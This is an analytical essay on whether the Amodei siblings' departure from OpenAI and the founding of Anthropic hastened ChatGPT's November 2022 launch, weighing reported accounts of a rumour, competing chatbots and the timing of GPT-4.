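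If OpenAI described the rule accurately, leaving ChatGPT out of the Deployment Safety Board's review was consistent with it. The threshold concerned what a model could do, and GPT-3.5 could do little that was new. ChatGPT was important because so many people used it, which a capability test would not have measured. So in version C, the Amodeis might have had a real say through a seat on the board, but that would not have been enough to stop the launch. They would also have needed the board to cover products that brought an existing model to a much wider public. Someone who wanted to slow adoption might well have asked for that, but it would have been a new rule.

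At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo put this to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, who commented on the assumption that it was true. Molo's claim does not concern ChatGPT, for which no review seems to have been required. Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, testified that Altman resisted oversight and said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Her testimony helps explain why an objection to a release might have failed.

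Microsoft's role in the Deployment Safety Board reflects how much OpenAI depended on Microsoft. According to Pedro Doria's wiki, Altman regarded Microsoft as the one partner that could supply the supercomputers he wanted, and saw commercial products as the way to pay for research. Anyone who opposed products in general therefore opposed the plan for funding the company. A few weeks' delay to a free chatbot would have been a much smaller request, and Altman could have granted it without upsetting that plan.

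### What a threat to leave was worth

Without a formal veto, the Amodeis could have applied the most pressure by threatening to resign and take people with them. Losing Dario and his team would have hurt OpenAI, because he had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that some in Silicon Valley see him as the visionary who pioneered GPT-3.

Dario had used this kind of pressure before. In early 2018, after a round of layoffs, he told Altman that he would stay only if Brockman and Sutskever were not in charge, and Altman promised that they wouldn't be. Mint reports that Dario then learned Altman had also promised the two men that they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job. Altman's promise to Dario therefore gave him less than he had thought.

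The siblings had more success when Brockman, a co-founder of the company, wanted to join the research on language models. Dario was research director at the time, and Daniela led the language project with Alec Radford, the researcher behind the first GPT model. She told Brockman that he couldn't work on it. Altman, the chief executive, lobbied for Brockman and asked her to find a solution. She offered to give up leading the project rather than let Brockman in, and Altman asked her to stay. Dario then listed his objections to Brockman at a staff meeting, and Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way.

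That dispute was over who would work on a research project, which fell within Dario's area, whereas releasing a product did not. Even in research, his victories did not make him feel secure. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarizes the Journal's reporting as a story of Dario repeatedly feeling sidelined, for instance when OpenAI left him out of a meeting with Barack Obama.

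A threat by the Amodeis to resign over ChatGPT would have worked if the loss Altman expected from them and their allies leaving, multiplied by the chance that they really would leave, was greater than the loss from postponing the launch.

The Amodeis could have pressed for a delay by threatening to quit. OpenAI would have lost a lot if they had left, especially if the makers of GPT-3 had still been there and had gone with them. If most of that team had already left, the threat would have been weaker. OpenAI would have weighed this threat against what it would lose by waiting, which depended on competitors. A delay would have mattered little if ChatGPT was just a demonstration, but much more if Altman believed that another company was about to launch first.

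The weak point is p. In the stay scenario, the Amodeis had already chosen not to resign over the release of GPT-3 or the Microsoft deal, so Altman would have had good reason to doubt that they would resign two years later over a free version of something already on sale. Leaving to start a competitor was also becoming more expensive. One person who left with Dario told Hao that the cost of training leading models would keep rising, so the group was "on a clock". Investors were willing to pay, as Anthropic found in 2022, but the siblings would have been starting more than a year later than they did.

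OpenAI's staff once changed a major decision by threatening to leave. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, hundreds of employees signed a letter saying they might resign, and he was soon chief executive again. The threat was unusually credible because Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and the other employees could have gone there too. A dozen researchers unhappy about a chatbot would have had much less leverage, and the episode suggests that most of the company would have sided with Altman in a dispute that divided the staff.

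The best evidence that the Amodeis had little influence is that they left. According to SuperSummary, Dario felt unable to work effectively for safety from within OpenAI. Hao reports that Dario and others had already taken their complaints about Altman to individual directors. The Amodeis knew the company far better than any outsider, and they concluded that it wasn't worth arguing any longer. But their judgement wasn't impartial. Hao thinks Dario also wanted more control over how AI was developed, and people who want to run their own company have a reason to believe they can't achieve anything in their present one.

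As chief technology officer, Murati had more authority over products than either sibling ever had, yet she testified that Altman set executives against one another and undermined her in her job. Her experience also suggests that Dario Amodei, as head of research, could hardly have counted on delaying a launch he disliked.

In versions A and B, an objection might have led to a few weeks of discussion or some extra testing if OpenAI felt no pressure from a competitor. It would probably not have stopped a launch that Altman thought urgent. In version C the siblings could have stopped one, but only because that version assumes Altman gave them the power to do so at the end of 2020. He had just won the argument over GPT-3, and his 2018 promise to Dario shows how much room he could leave himself when he made a concession. To hold back ChatGPT against his wishes, the Amodeis would have needed a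 written veto broad enough to cover a product that nobody had yet thought of.

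## Reports that fear of Anthropic triggered the launch

The Amodeis would probably have lost an argument over ChatGPT if Altman thought the launch was urgent. Several reporters say he did in November 2022, because he had heard that Anthropic had a chatbot coming. If the reporters are right, the Amodeis' departure affected the launch date mainly because they founded a competitor, rather than because they were no longer at OpenAI to object.

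### Four accounts of the decision

The New York Times published the earliest account in February 2023, about two months after the launch. The full text is available in Khaleej Times as *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. Three people with knowledge of OpenAI's inner workings told the newspaper that some executives feared "rival companies" would upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was ready. The article doesn't name these companies, and it mentions Anthropic only near the end, as a start-up reportedly trying to raise $300 million.

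Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" that a rumour about an Anthropic chatbot had pushed OpenAI's leaders to hurry out their own. The Atlantic published the article on 19 November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Hao and Warzel had interviewed ten current and former employees for it, according to *The Saga at OpenAI* (Hendrix, 2023), a podcast conversation with Hao.

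Hao told the story again in *Empire of AI* (2025), for which she interviewed about 260 people. She reports there that the rumour was wrong and that Anthropic was not planning an imminent release.

Reuters published the most detailed account of the timing in June 2026. Seetharaman and Wang's *Anthropic contre OpenAI*, the French version, attributes it to four people familiar with the matter. The English version, which Inside Retail reprinted, opens with the claim that without the rivalry between the two companies, the generative AI boom "might not have arrived so quickly".

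### From a March plan to a two-week deadline

For most of 2022, OpenAI's staff were working towards GPT-4. The three people who spoke to The New York Times said OpenAI planned to release it in early 2023 along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. The four who spoke to Reuters said officials had "at one point" considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023.

The newspaper's version is better evidence that such a plan existed, because it was published before GPT-4 was released. By 2026 it was well known that GPT-4 had come out in March, so the Reuters sources may have filled in the month from memory of the actual release. "Considered" is also weaker than "planned". We can safely say only that OpenAI expected to offer a chatbot with GPT-4 early in 2023.

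In mid-November, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One of Reuters's sources remembered the message as "we got to ship this in two weeks". According to Khaleej Times, an executive announced that OpenAI would release a free chatbot called "Chat with GPT-3.5". This confused some employees, who had spent the year preparing a much better model.

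The announcement came 13 days before the launch, around 17 November 2022, and GPT-4 came out 117 days after the announcement. If OpenAI had kept to the idea of a joint launch, and GPT-4 had still appeared when it did, the staff would have had nearly four months to prepare the chatbot instead of less than two weeks.

OpenAI met the deadline mainly by using an older model. Reuters writes that Altman directed staff to "develop" a chatbot, but Schulman's team had already been working on one for most of the year, and The New York Times describes OpenAI reviving and updating it. The company also released one chatbot instead of the several it had planned, and accepted faults that waiting for GPT-4 might have reduced. The launch version often made things up, and Liam Fedus told The Verge that it "couldn't even do arithmetic".

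In the Atlantic article, as quoted by Willison (2023), Hao and Warzel write that many employees who weren't directly involved in the launch, including some in safety roles, did not realize it had happened. Others bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

The New York Times describes a fear at OpenAI of being upstaged. OpenAI was about to present GPT-4 as a great advance, and the presentation would have had less effect if another company had already shown the public a good chatbot. OpenAI could prevent that just by being first, so it had a reason to rush even though it expected few people to use ChatGPT. Releasing a finished model for free must have looked like an easy way to be first.

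### How a false rumour can be a cause

Reuters reported that OpenAI had heard Anthropic was working on a chatbot, which was true, but in Hao's account the rumour was that Anthropic was about to release one, which was false. Only the rumour of an imminent release explains the two-week deadline, because a chatbot that Anthropic kept for its own research could not have upstaged OpenAI.

Altman's order to launch depended on what he thought Anthropic would do, and he could not see its actual plans. His belief could therefore have led to the launch even if it was false.

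The rumour was false, but it wouldn't have arisen if Anthropic hadn't existed. People at OpenAI would hardly have believed it about a company that couldn't build a good chatbot. They knew Anthropic could build one because some of the makers of GPT-3 worked there, and they had apparently also heard some true information about Claude.

Anthropic's restraint did nothing to prevent this. The company had decided not to launch first but had not said so publicly, and outsiders can't easily tell a company that is holding a product back from one that is preparing to launch it. A public promise in the summer of 2022, an example of what Toner and her co-authors call "tying hands," might have helped. But it would also have revealed that Anthropic had something worth holding back, and Altman might not have believed the promise.

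The case that Anthropic was essential is also weaker because the rumour was false. Another company could have taken Anthropic's place without really being about to launch, provided people saw it as a plausible threat. Google apparently was one in the dispute over GPT-3.

### Whether Claude inspired ChatGPT or only set the date

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was the commenter there who argued that word of Claude's abilities had reached OpenAI. In March 2023 he wrote that his best guess was that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT "in substantial parts" because someone had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude and found it very impressive. He gave this a probability of only about 30 per cent, because there were many other possible explanations.

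His guess is consistent with the reply that Anthropic could show restraint and still put pressure on OpenAI. Another participant pointed out that OpenAI was the company that released ChatGPT. If it hadn't, the wave of excitement would not have come for some time, since Anthropic was keeping Claude private.

That is a fair point about blame, but it doesn't settle why OpenAI launched ChatGPT when it did. Even if Anthropic isn't to blame for the launch, OpenAI might not have launched then without Anthropic. Only the cause matters for judging what would have happened if the Amodeis had stayed.

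Habryka's guess is about why OpenAI built ChatGPT, while Hao's and Reuters' accounts are about why OpenAI released it in November. Either could be true without the other. Claude might have inspired OpenAI to build a chatbot without affecting the release date, or OpenAI might have rushed to release ChatGPT because of a rumour, even if Claude had no influence on the decision to build it.

There is little evidence that Claude inspired the product. Schulman's account of how WebGPT led to a conversational model doesn't require an outside example, and the super-assistant group had its own reasons for wanting a chat product. OpenAI was also selling instruction-following models before Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022. A weaker version of Habryka's idea is more plausible. Staff who had tried GPT-4 had lost interest in the older chat model, and hearing that outsiders were impressed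 by a similar model could have convinced them theirs was worth showing to the public.

The claim about the date is much better supported. Several reporters describe a sudden change of plan, and a rumour explains why OpenAI revived a neglected model in mid-November when the model itself had not changed.

The two claims imply different delays. If OpenAI needed Claude to get the idea, then without Anthropic it might have had no chatbot to release in November or March, unless the future makers of Claude had come up with the idea at OpenAI. If Claude affected only the launch date, OpenAI would still have had Schulman's model and could have released it later.

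### How far the reports can be trusted

The total number of people the reporters interviewed is a poor measure of the evidence about the launch. Hao interviewed 260 people for a book about OpenAI and the industry around it, and most of them could not have known anything about a decision that a few executives made in November 2022. The same may be true of some of the ten employees interviewed for the Atlantic article. OpenAI had only around 375 employees in early 2023, according to Altman, and few of them would have heard the executives discuss their reasons.

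The accounts are also not independent. Willison noted when the Atlantic article came out that it drew on Hao's research for her book, so the article and the book should count as one investigation. The four people who spoke to Reuters could include the three who spoke to The New York Times, and Hao may have interviewed the same people. In the worst case, all the accounts come from about four unnamed witnesses.

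Witnesses can also pick up a story from earlier coverage. When Reuters published its report, the Atlantic article was two and a half years old and Hao's book had been out for a year. A former employee who remembered only the sudden deadline could have learned the explanation later and come to remember it as common knowledge at the time. The New York Times sources are the least likely to have done this, since they spoke within about ten weeks of the decision, but they are not on record as having named Anthropic.

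By the time Hao and Warzel's article appeared, people at OpenAI had new reasons to think about Anthropic. Reuters reports that directors trying to resolve the crisis over Altman's dismissal briefly discussed with Dario Amodei merging the two companies under his leadership, and that this infuriated many employees. Hao told Hendrix that OpenAI had split into a faction that wanted to build on ChatGPT's success and one that saw the launch as proof that AI development should slow down. A member of the second faction would have had a motive to describe ChatGPT as rushed. Hao said of the leaks about the dismissal that it was unclear "who is driving the narratives".

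Habryka's comment adds a little support because he connected Claude with ChatGPT eight months before the Atlantic article, so the link cannot have been invented during the November crisis. But he may have been repeating gossip that the reporters later heard from other people.

None of the accounts quotes a named decision-maker confirming the story. OpenAI declined to comment to The New York Times. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters on the rivalry between their chief executives, and Schulman did not respond. OpenAI's silence is weak evidence either way. A company that presents itself as careful would not want to admit rushing a launch out of fear of a competitor, but it could also have issued a denial if it had a simple one to give.

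People who have spoken on the record explain the decision differently. Fedus and his colleague Christina Kim told The Verge that Schulman cast the deciding vote, along with Altman, because they wanted to get AI into people's hands. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, recalled that the executive team spent an entire meeting some weeks before the launch debating whether to release the tool at all. According to OODA Loop, he told CNBC that "people were not 100% sure" whether it was right or worth their time, and that Altman argued for "just trying it".

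These accounts do not contradict the rumour. An executive can want people to try a product and also want to beat a competitor, and Altman could have given the first reason in a meeting prompted by the second. The phrase "weeks before" could place the meeting before or after the executives heard the rumour in mid-November. If the meeting came first, they were already considering a release, and the rumour may have settled their disagreement about it. If the meeting came afterwards, they were deciding whether to act on the rumour.

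A message from the time would be better evidence than any of these recollections, but none in which Altman explains the launch date seems to have become public. The 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit was an obvious place for one to emerge, but the testimony about ChatGPT that newspapers reported was about the board's lack of notice. Reuters cites a deposition by a former OpenAI executive only on the proposed merger with Anthropic. For the events of November 2022, it relies on unnamed sources, which it would have needed less if it had found a document.

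The order and the deadline are the best-supported part of the story. Three sets of reporters describe them, and Turley has confirmed on the record both the working title "Chat with GPT-3.5" and the very short preparation. Fear of competitors is also well supported. The New York Times reported it within months, when ChatGPT's makers had no old quarrel over Anthropic to reargue in public. It is less certain that the competitor was Anthropic. That claim depends on Hao and Reuters, who may have had the same informants, but nobody involved has named a different competitor, and Anthropic did have a chatbot that people at OpenAI could have heard about. It is more likely than not that the rumour about Anthropic moved the date.

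### The launch date without Anthropic

In version B of the stay scenario, Anthropic doesn't exist and no private Claude is running in another company's Slack, so nobody can tell Altman in mid-November that Anthropic is about to launch. If that rumour made him order ChatGPT's launch, he doesn't order it that week, and OpenAI carries on preparing GPT-4 and keeps the chat model for later.

The rivalry effect would be the full 104 days if Altman had then waited for GPT-4, and zero if some other pressure had led him to launch at the end of November anyway. We can't determine from the reports about the rumour which would have happened.

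The same reasoning applies to version C, which also has no Anthropic, but not to version A. If the five other founders whom Fortune counts had still left and started a company, as in version A, that company would have included people who had worked on GPT-3 and knew how to build a chatbot. A rumour that it was about to launch would have sounded nearly as credible as the one Altman heard. The company would not have needed a product ready for release, since the real rumour was false. OpenAI would have had much the same reason to hurry, so the rivalry effect would be close to zero.

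Altman might have worried less about a company that Dario Amodei did not run. Reuters describes the tension between the two men as a driving force in the industry, and many OpenAI employees took Amodei's departure as a rebuke to Altman. If part of Altman's reaction was personal, a rumour about less prominent former colleagues might not have moved him to act within two weeks. A company without Amodei might also have raised less money and built its chatbot more slowly.

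But Amodei was also the chief executive who held Claude back. Under another leader, the employees who worried less about a race might have won the debate in the summer of 2022. OpenAI would then have faced a real competing chatbot months before it heard the false rumour, and Schulman's team already had a model it could have rushed out in response. In version A, ChatGPT could therefore have launched earlier because the siblings stayed.

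## Whether OpenAI would have launched in November anyway

If the rumour about Anthropic was OpenAI's only reason to launch, then without Anthropic the chat model would have stayed private until GPT-4 was ready. But several accounts of the decision don't mention Anthropic and give other reasons, most of which OpenAI would still have had.

### Shelved in the autumn, revived in November

Forbes published one such account in February 2023. According to the passage Willison (2025) quotes, Altman and his colleagues decided in the autumn of 2022 to shelve the chatbot and work on versions for particular fields. They reversed that decision in November, after those alternatives had failed to catch on inside the company and tools like Stable Diffusion had set off a boom in AI. Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, had come out in August, as Nolan notes in *OpenAI staff didn't think ChatGPT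 would be 'useful'*.

People who worked on the specialised versions agree that those versions failed, but differ on why. Brockman told Kahn that OpenAI lacked the right data to train expert chatbots, and that releasing the general one was almost a "Hail Mary". According to *Nick Turley on ChatGPT*, an interview summary, volunteers spent a couple of months on prototypes such as a meeting bot and a coding tool. Users kept trying to use each prototype for everything else the model could do, so the team concluded it should ship something open-ended.

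Either way, OpenAI would have returned to the general chatbot even without hearing anything about Anthropic. Schulman's team had also kept improving the model after OpenAI shelved the product. He told Patel that the team had been thinking about a public release, and that after GPT-4 arrived it combined its chat data with its instruction-following data.

The events in the Forbes account explain why OpenAI was open to reviving the chatbot that autumn, but not why it suddenly wanted one within two weeks. By mid-November, Stable Diffusion had been out for nearly three months, and a prototype's failure to catch on is gradual.

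### Reasons for going before GPT-4

Some of the team wanted to wait because GPT-4 was a much better model and OpenAI was already developing features for it, such as web browsing. Liam Fedus and Christina Kim told The Verge that colleagues also wanted something more polished because they had seen other companies' half-finished bots fail. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at Microsoft's developer conference earlier in the year, but few people noticed.

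The people who wanted to go first had several arguments that did not depend on a competitor, including the value of user feedback. Roose's *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023), the New York Times article that first reported the fear of rivals, adds that executives expected an early release on an old model to help them improve the new one. Sandhini Agarwal likewise told Heaven that OpenAI wanted the public's help in fixing flaws. According to the summary of Turley's interview, the API was a poor substitute for a public release because OpenAI heard from users only through developers, and changing a model could break the developers' apps.

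Altman gave another argument in Stratechery's 2025 *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He had come to think that releasing GPT-4 and a chat interface together would make people feel that a machine had passed the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a computer from a human by conversation. So he preferred to spread the shock over two releases. Brockman added a practical argument in Stratechery's September 2026 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He had seen ChatGPT as a way to test the infrastructure for serving a language model before GPT-4 needed it.

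The argument about feedback is the best supported, because Roose's sources gave it soon after the decision. Altman and Brockman were speaking years later, when having planned ahead for GPT-4 made them look good. Brockman's version also doesn't quite match what he told Kahn in January 2023, when he called the release a last resort and said he hadn't known whether it would work.

Kahn also raised the possibility that OpenAI, which was raising a large sum, timed the launch to impress investors. OpenAI called the overlap a coincidence. That is believable, because it could have impressed investors more by showing them GPT-4 in private than by releasing a model its own staff found dull.

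Releasing ChatGPT to gather feedback, soften the shock of GPT-4 and test the servers made sense only if it came out some time before GPT-4. Altman says OpenAI still expected to launch GPT-4 in January, so anyone convinced by these arguments had to release the chatbot in November or December. If they had been overruled, it would have come out with GPT-4.

### The holidays as a deadline

The approaching holidays could explain the two-week deadline, which has been the main reason for believing that OpenAI feared an imminent launch by Anthropic. Altman recalled thinking that if OpenAI was going to release the chatbot separately, it should do so before the holidays. On an OpenAI (2025) podcast with guests Turley and chief research officer Mark Chen, one speaker called the holidays a "natural forcing function". Thanksgiving fell on 24 November. A company that decided in mid-November to release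 something before Christmas had only about four working weeks, and might well have aimed for the end of November.

The deadline is therefore weaker evidence for the rumour than it first appears. But the change of plan in mid-November still needs an explanation, and the rumour is the only reported reason that was new that week. The executives could have made the arguments about feedback, shock and infrastructure at any time since GPT-4 finished training in August, but they had shelved the chatbot instead.

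None of the accounts that leave out Anthropic rules out competition as a factor. Altman remembers saying "Let's do it" himself, but Schulman could still have cast the deciding vote, since both men wanted an early release. Researchers would mostly have heard the arguments about the product, while executives would have been more likely to discuss a rumour about a competitor. Altman also had a reason to leave Anthropic out when Stratechery asked him for the story in 2025, because by then it was a serious rival and mentioning it would have meant sharing the credit.

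Altman's memory for dates is unreliable, though. He placed the decision shortly after Thanksgiving, whereas The Verge reports that the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans to prepare for the launch. He was probably thinking of the final go-ahead, since he remembered coming back from a holiday to find the product ready to launch.

OpenAI could still have called off the launch the night before. On the OpenAI podcast, one of the guests recalled that Ilya Sutskever asked the model ten hard questions that night and found only about five of the answers acceptable, so OpenAI had to decide whether to release it at all. The speakers also said it was always tempting to spend two more weeks training a better model. That would have moved the launch to 14 December.

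Sutskever's doubts and the wish for a better model would have been harder to overrule if nobody had believed a competitor was about to launch. Two weeks of extra training could also have turned into a delay of 63 to 90 days if, as one speaker remarked, products that miss a certain point in November tend not to appear until February. Another speaker replied that this was how big technology companies think and that OpenAI was more flexible.

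### Other companies that might have caused the same alarm

Even without Anthropic, OpenAI might have been alarmed by another company. At least five chatbots or similar systems from other developers were known by the time ChatGPT launched.

| System | Date | Who could use it | Reported reaction at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LaMDA | Announced May 2021, limited test from August 2022 | People Google admitted from a waiting list | Schulman knew the research and thought it suited to entertainment |
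| Meta's BlenderBot 3 | August 2022 | The public in the United States | Its failure made some employees doubt ChatGPT |
| Character.AI | Public test from September 2022 | Anyone | None |
| DeepMind's Sparrow | September 2022 | Nobody outside the company | None |
| Meta's Galactica | November 2022 | Anyone, for three days | Its failure added to the team's worries |

Character.AI is the most informative case. Two engineers who had worked on LaMDA at Google founded the company, and it opened its free chatbots to the public more than two months before ChatGPT launched. No one has reported that OpenAI hurried in response. Character.AI's chatbots played invented characters, however, and OpenAI was building an assistant, so it might not have worried about being upstaged. Schulman made a similar distinction when he told Patel that Google's chatbots, LaMDA and the earlier Meena, were mostly for fun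 and would not have helped him rewrite his code.

Sparrow was closer to ChatGPT. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had trained it with human feedback to answer questions and follow rules. But DeepMind published only a paper, and there seems to have been no rumour of a launch.

Meta's two releases may have made OpenAI more cautious. Galactica, which wrote scientific text and was not a general chatbot, went online on 15 November and produced convincing nonsense. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days, around the time OpenAI's executives ordered their own chatbot. OpenAI's staff were citing Galactica as a reason to wait, so the executives probably did not see it as a reason to hurry.

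The lack of reports about how OpenAI reacted to Character.AI and Sparrow proves little, since few reporters have asked. Still, OpenAI didn't launch its own chatbot when two others were released to the public in August and September. Anthropic was different because former OpenAI employees were building the same kind of assistant there with much the same method. It is therefore less likely that another company would have alarmed OpenAI in the same way in the same two weeks.

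Google was the most plausible substitute, since a rumour about Google had apparently been enough to get GPT-3 released in 2020. But Google was not about to launch anything. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, changed the company's plans within nine days of ChatGPT's release. Google's top lawyer then had to persuade a council of executives to give up its usual caution. A false rumour about Google could still have reached OpenAI, but there is no way to say when.

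Google was hurrying to respond to ChatGPT. Without ChatGPT, it would presumably have kept its own chatbot in limited testing for longer, giving OpenAI more time. We therefore can't assume that the chatbots of early 2023 would have forced OpenAI to launch.

OpenAI's own API was another source of pressure. Schulman told Patel that shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI had released another model for following instructions, and that anyone who put a chat interface on it would have got "decently close". An outside developer could therefore have built a passable imitation of ChatGPT that winter. If the imitation had become popular, OpenAI would have seen the traffic on its own servers, and it already had a better version.

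### How firm the March date was

The 104-day delay depends on OpenAI releasing a chatbot with GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. But Altman says that in November the company still expected to launch GPT-4 in January. A January launch would have made the delay 32 to 62 days. Officials had merely considered March, according to the Reuters report in Inside Retail.

People who wrote about GPT-4 before its release did not know the date either. On 25 January, Kahn wrote that it might come "perhaps even imminently". On 3 February, Roose wrote that OpenAI still planned to release it that year. Brockman mentioned March when explaining the reasoning behind ChatGPT, but like the Reuters sources, he was speaking in 2026 and may just have been giving the actual release date.

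ChatGPT may have delayed GPT-4. Brockman recalls that so many people used ChatGPT that every system broke. Staff had to rebuild the login system and move more efficient code from research into the product. Without that work, OpenAI might have released GPT-4 in January or February.

The launch might also have taken longer. Schulman told Patel that early versions of GPT-4 often made things up and sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs". Brockman says OpenAI held the finished model back for six months. With no public waiting for GPT-4 and no Anthropic to worry about, OpenAI could have held it back for a few more months, perhaps if someone like Dario Amodei had asked. OpenAI would also have had no experience running a popular chatbot, so the failures of December 2022 would have happened during the launch of its most important model.

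Cost could also have delayed a free chatbot. When OpenAI released GPT-4, only paying subscribers could use it in ChatGPT, and everyone else stayed on GPT-3.5. Even GPT-3.5 cost "single-digit cents" per conversation, according to a post by Altman that Roose quotes. In the no-rumour case, OpenAI might have launched GPT-4 with a paid chatbot or a waiting list. Neither would count as a free, general chatbot, so the delay could have exceeded 104 days even if GPT-4 had arrived on time. But OpenAI could cheaply have offered the GPT-3.5 chatbot to everyone else on the same day.

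### Microsoft's Bing chat

Microsoft's chat version of Bing would have limited how long OpenAI could wait. In early 2023, OpenAI told Heaven only that Bing used a "next-generation" model that Microsoft had customised for search, but Altman has since confirmed to Stratechery that the model was GPT-4, launched there for the first time. Microsoft was probably already working on the new Bing when ChatGPT appeared, because the 69 days between the two launches would hardly have been enough to adapt a new model to a large search engine.

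Once the public could talk to GPT-4 through Bing, OpenAI would have gained little by holding back a weaker chatbot. Its partner Microsoft would have upstaged it, and the public would already have had the surprise that Altman wanted to soften. OpenAI would then probably have released its own chatbot within weeks.

But Microsoft might not have launched Bing chat in February without ChatGPT. Kahn, citing the technology publication The Information, described a plan to build ChatGPT into Bing, which suggests that ChatGPT's popularity at least shaped the product. Bing had about 3 per cent of the search market and Google more than 90, so Microsoft had good reason to move while Google was in disarray. Otherwise, Microsoft could have spent the spring testing. It could also have asked OpenAI not to release a free chatbot that would compete with Bing, and OpenAI, which was negotiating an investment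 of up to $10 billion, would have found it hard to refuse. Nobody has reported such a request. Bing chat makes a delay into the summer of 2023 unlikely, but ChatGPT could still have launched as late as April or May.

### The dates that remain without the rumour

The earliest plausible date is 30 November. Altman and Schulman both wanted an early release, the specialised versions had failed, and the holidays were close. For the same reasons, OpenAI could have launched in the first half of December, about two weeks later. It is very unlikely to have launched around Christmas, so the next likely dates are in January and February, either with GPT-4 or just before it if GPT-4 was late. After that comes the joint launch in March, and then a few weeks in the spring if both GPT-4 and Bing had been delayed.

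Without the rumour, the delay could have been anything from zero to somewhat more than 104 days. A launch in 2023 seems more likely than one in 2022. By Altman's account, most of his colleagues were against releasing the older model, and he had known about GPT-4 since August without overruling them. Unless something else had changed his mind in the few weeks before Christmas, the easiest course would have been to wait for GPT-4.

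## Whether OpenAI would have had a chatbot sooner

If the Amodeis and their colleagues had stayed, OpenAI would have heard no rumour about Anthropic, but it would have kept the people who built Claude. They had a working chatbot months before ChatGPT came out. If they had built it at OpenAI, Altman would have decided when to release it, and he was more willing to release things than Dario Amodei was. ChatGPT might then have launched in the spring or summer of 2022.

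OpenAI would have launched a chatbot sooner only if the group had given it a good chat model before Schulman's team did, and OpenAI had released that model.

### What the group did on GPT-2 and GPT-3

According to Hao's *Empire of AI*, one of Dario's teams began exploring how to train AI systems from human feedback in 2017, starting with a simulated figure that learned to do backflips. He wanted to move on to language, but the first GPT model was too limited, so he worked with Alec Radford on GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

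Dario wanted a much bigger jump for GPT-3. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand Nvidia chips, and he proposed training a single model on all of them at once. Researchers then considered a few dozen chips large-scale. Hao writes that many colleagues doubted the idea would work and that some argued for growing more gradually.

Research by the same circle supported the jump. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as a power law when the model, its training data or the computing power grows. Under a power law, every tenfold increase multiplies the loss by the same factor, so researchers can test small models and estimate how well a large one will predict text before they pay for it. Five of the paper's ten authors later worked at Anthropic, including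 the two who led the research.

The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), credits Tom Brown, Ben Mann, Dario Amodei and Nick Ryder with running the experiments on training the model. The first three left for Anthropic. Mann had also gathered and filtered the training text with Radford, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had predicted that a giant model would keep improving.

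In 2025 a critic of Anthropic argued on two forums that these researchers had removed most of the obstacles to a product like ChatGPT, first by scaling up GPT and then by competing with OpenAI. An Anthropic employee replied that many of the factual claims were wrong and that Hao, on whom the critic relied heavily, was not a reliable source on Anthropic. The GPT-3 paper confirms the group's technical role independently of Hao. But OpenAI would have had GPT-3 whether or not the group stayed, so their record matters here only as evidence of how much more they might have done for OpenAI in 2021 and 2022.

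### What OpenAI lost

OpenAI lost people who knew how to train very large models, but it kept others. Jeffrey Wu, who had helped build GPT-3's training infrastructure, became a main author on the InstructGPT paper. Jan Leike had just arrived to lead the alignment team when the others left, according to a user in *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*.

Nobody who worked on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 seems to have said publicly whether the departures slowed those models down, and the dates are only suggestive. OpenAI took from May 2020 until early 2022 to get from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, but then finished GPT-4 by August 2022. Losing several of its most experienced model builders might well have slowed OpenAI before GPT-3.5, but it might also have needed that time to prepare the computers and software for GPT-4, whoever was on the staff.

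Any such slowdown matters because, without the rumour, OpenAI would quite possibly have launched its chatbot together with GPT-4. If the group had stayed and helped finish GPT-4 two months sooner (an invented figure), and OpenAI had tested it for as long as it really did, the joint launch would have come in January 2023 rather than March. But Hao describes Dario as wanting to build quickly and release slowly, so he might have asked OpenAI to spend the two months on safety work instead.

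### Three papers on assistants

The research the two companies published after the split shows how far each had got. Anthropic described its first assistant in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, December 2021). OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022 and explained it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, March 2022). Anthropic described its next assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022).

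| | Anthropic's first assistant | InstructGPT | Anthropic's second assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | December 2021 | March 2022 | April 2022 |
| Parameters | 13 million to 52 billion | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | 13 million to 52 billion |
| Method | A long prompt, then distillation | Imitation of written examples, then RLHF | Distillation, then RLHF |
| Dialogue | Yes | Chat made up 8.4 per cent of customers' prompts | Yes |
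| Main result | The prompt improved behaviour at almost no cost to large models' abilities | Raters preferred the smallest version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 | Raters preferred its replies to those of hired writers about 57 per cent of the time |

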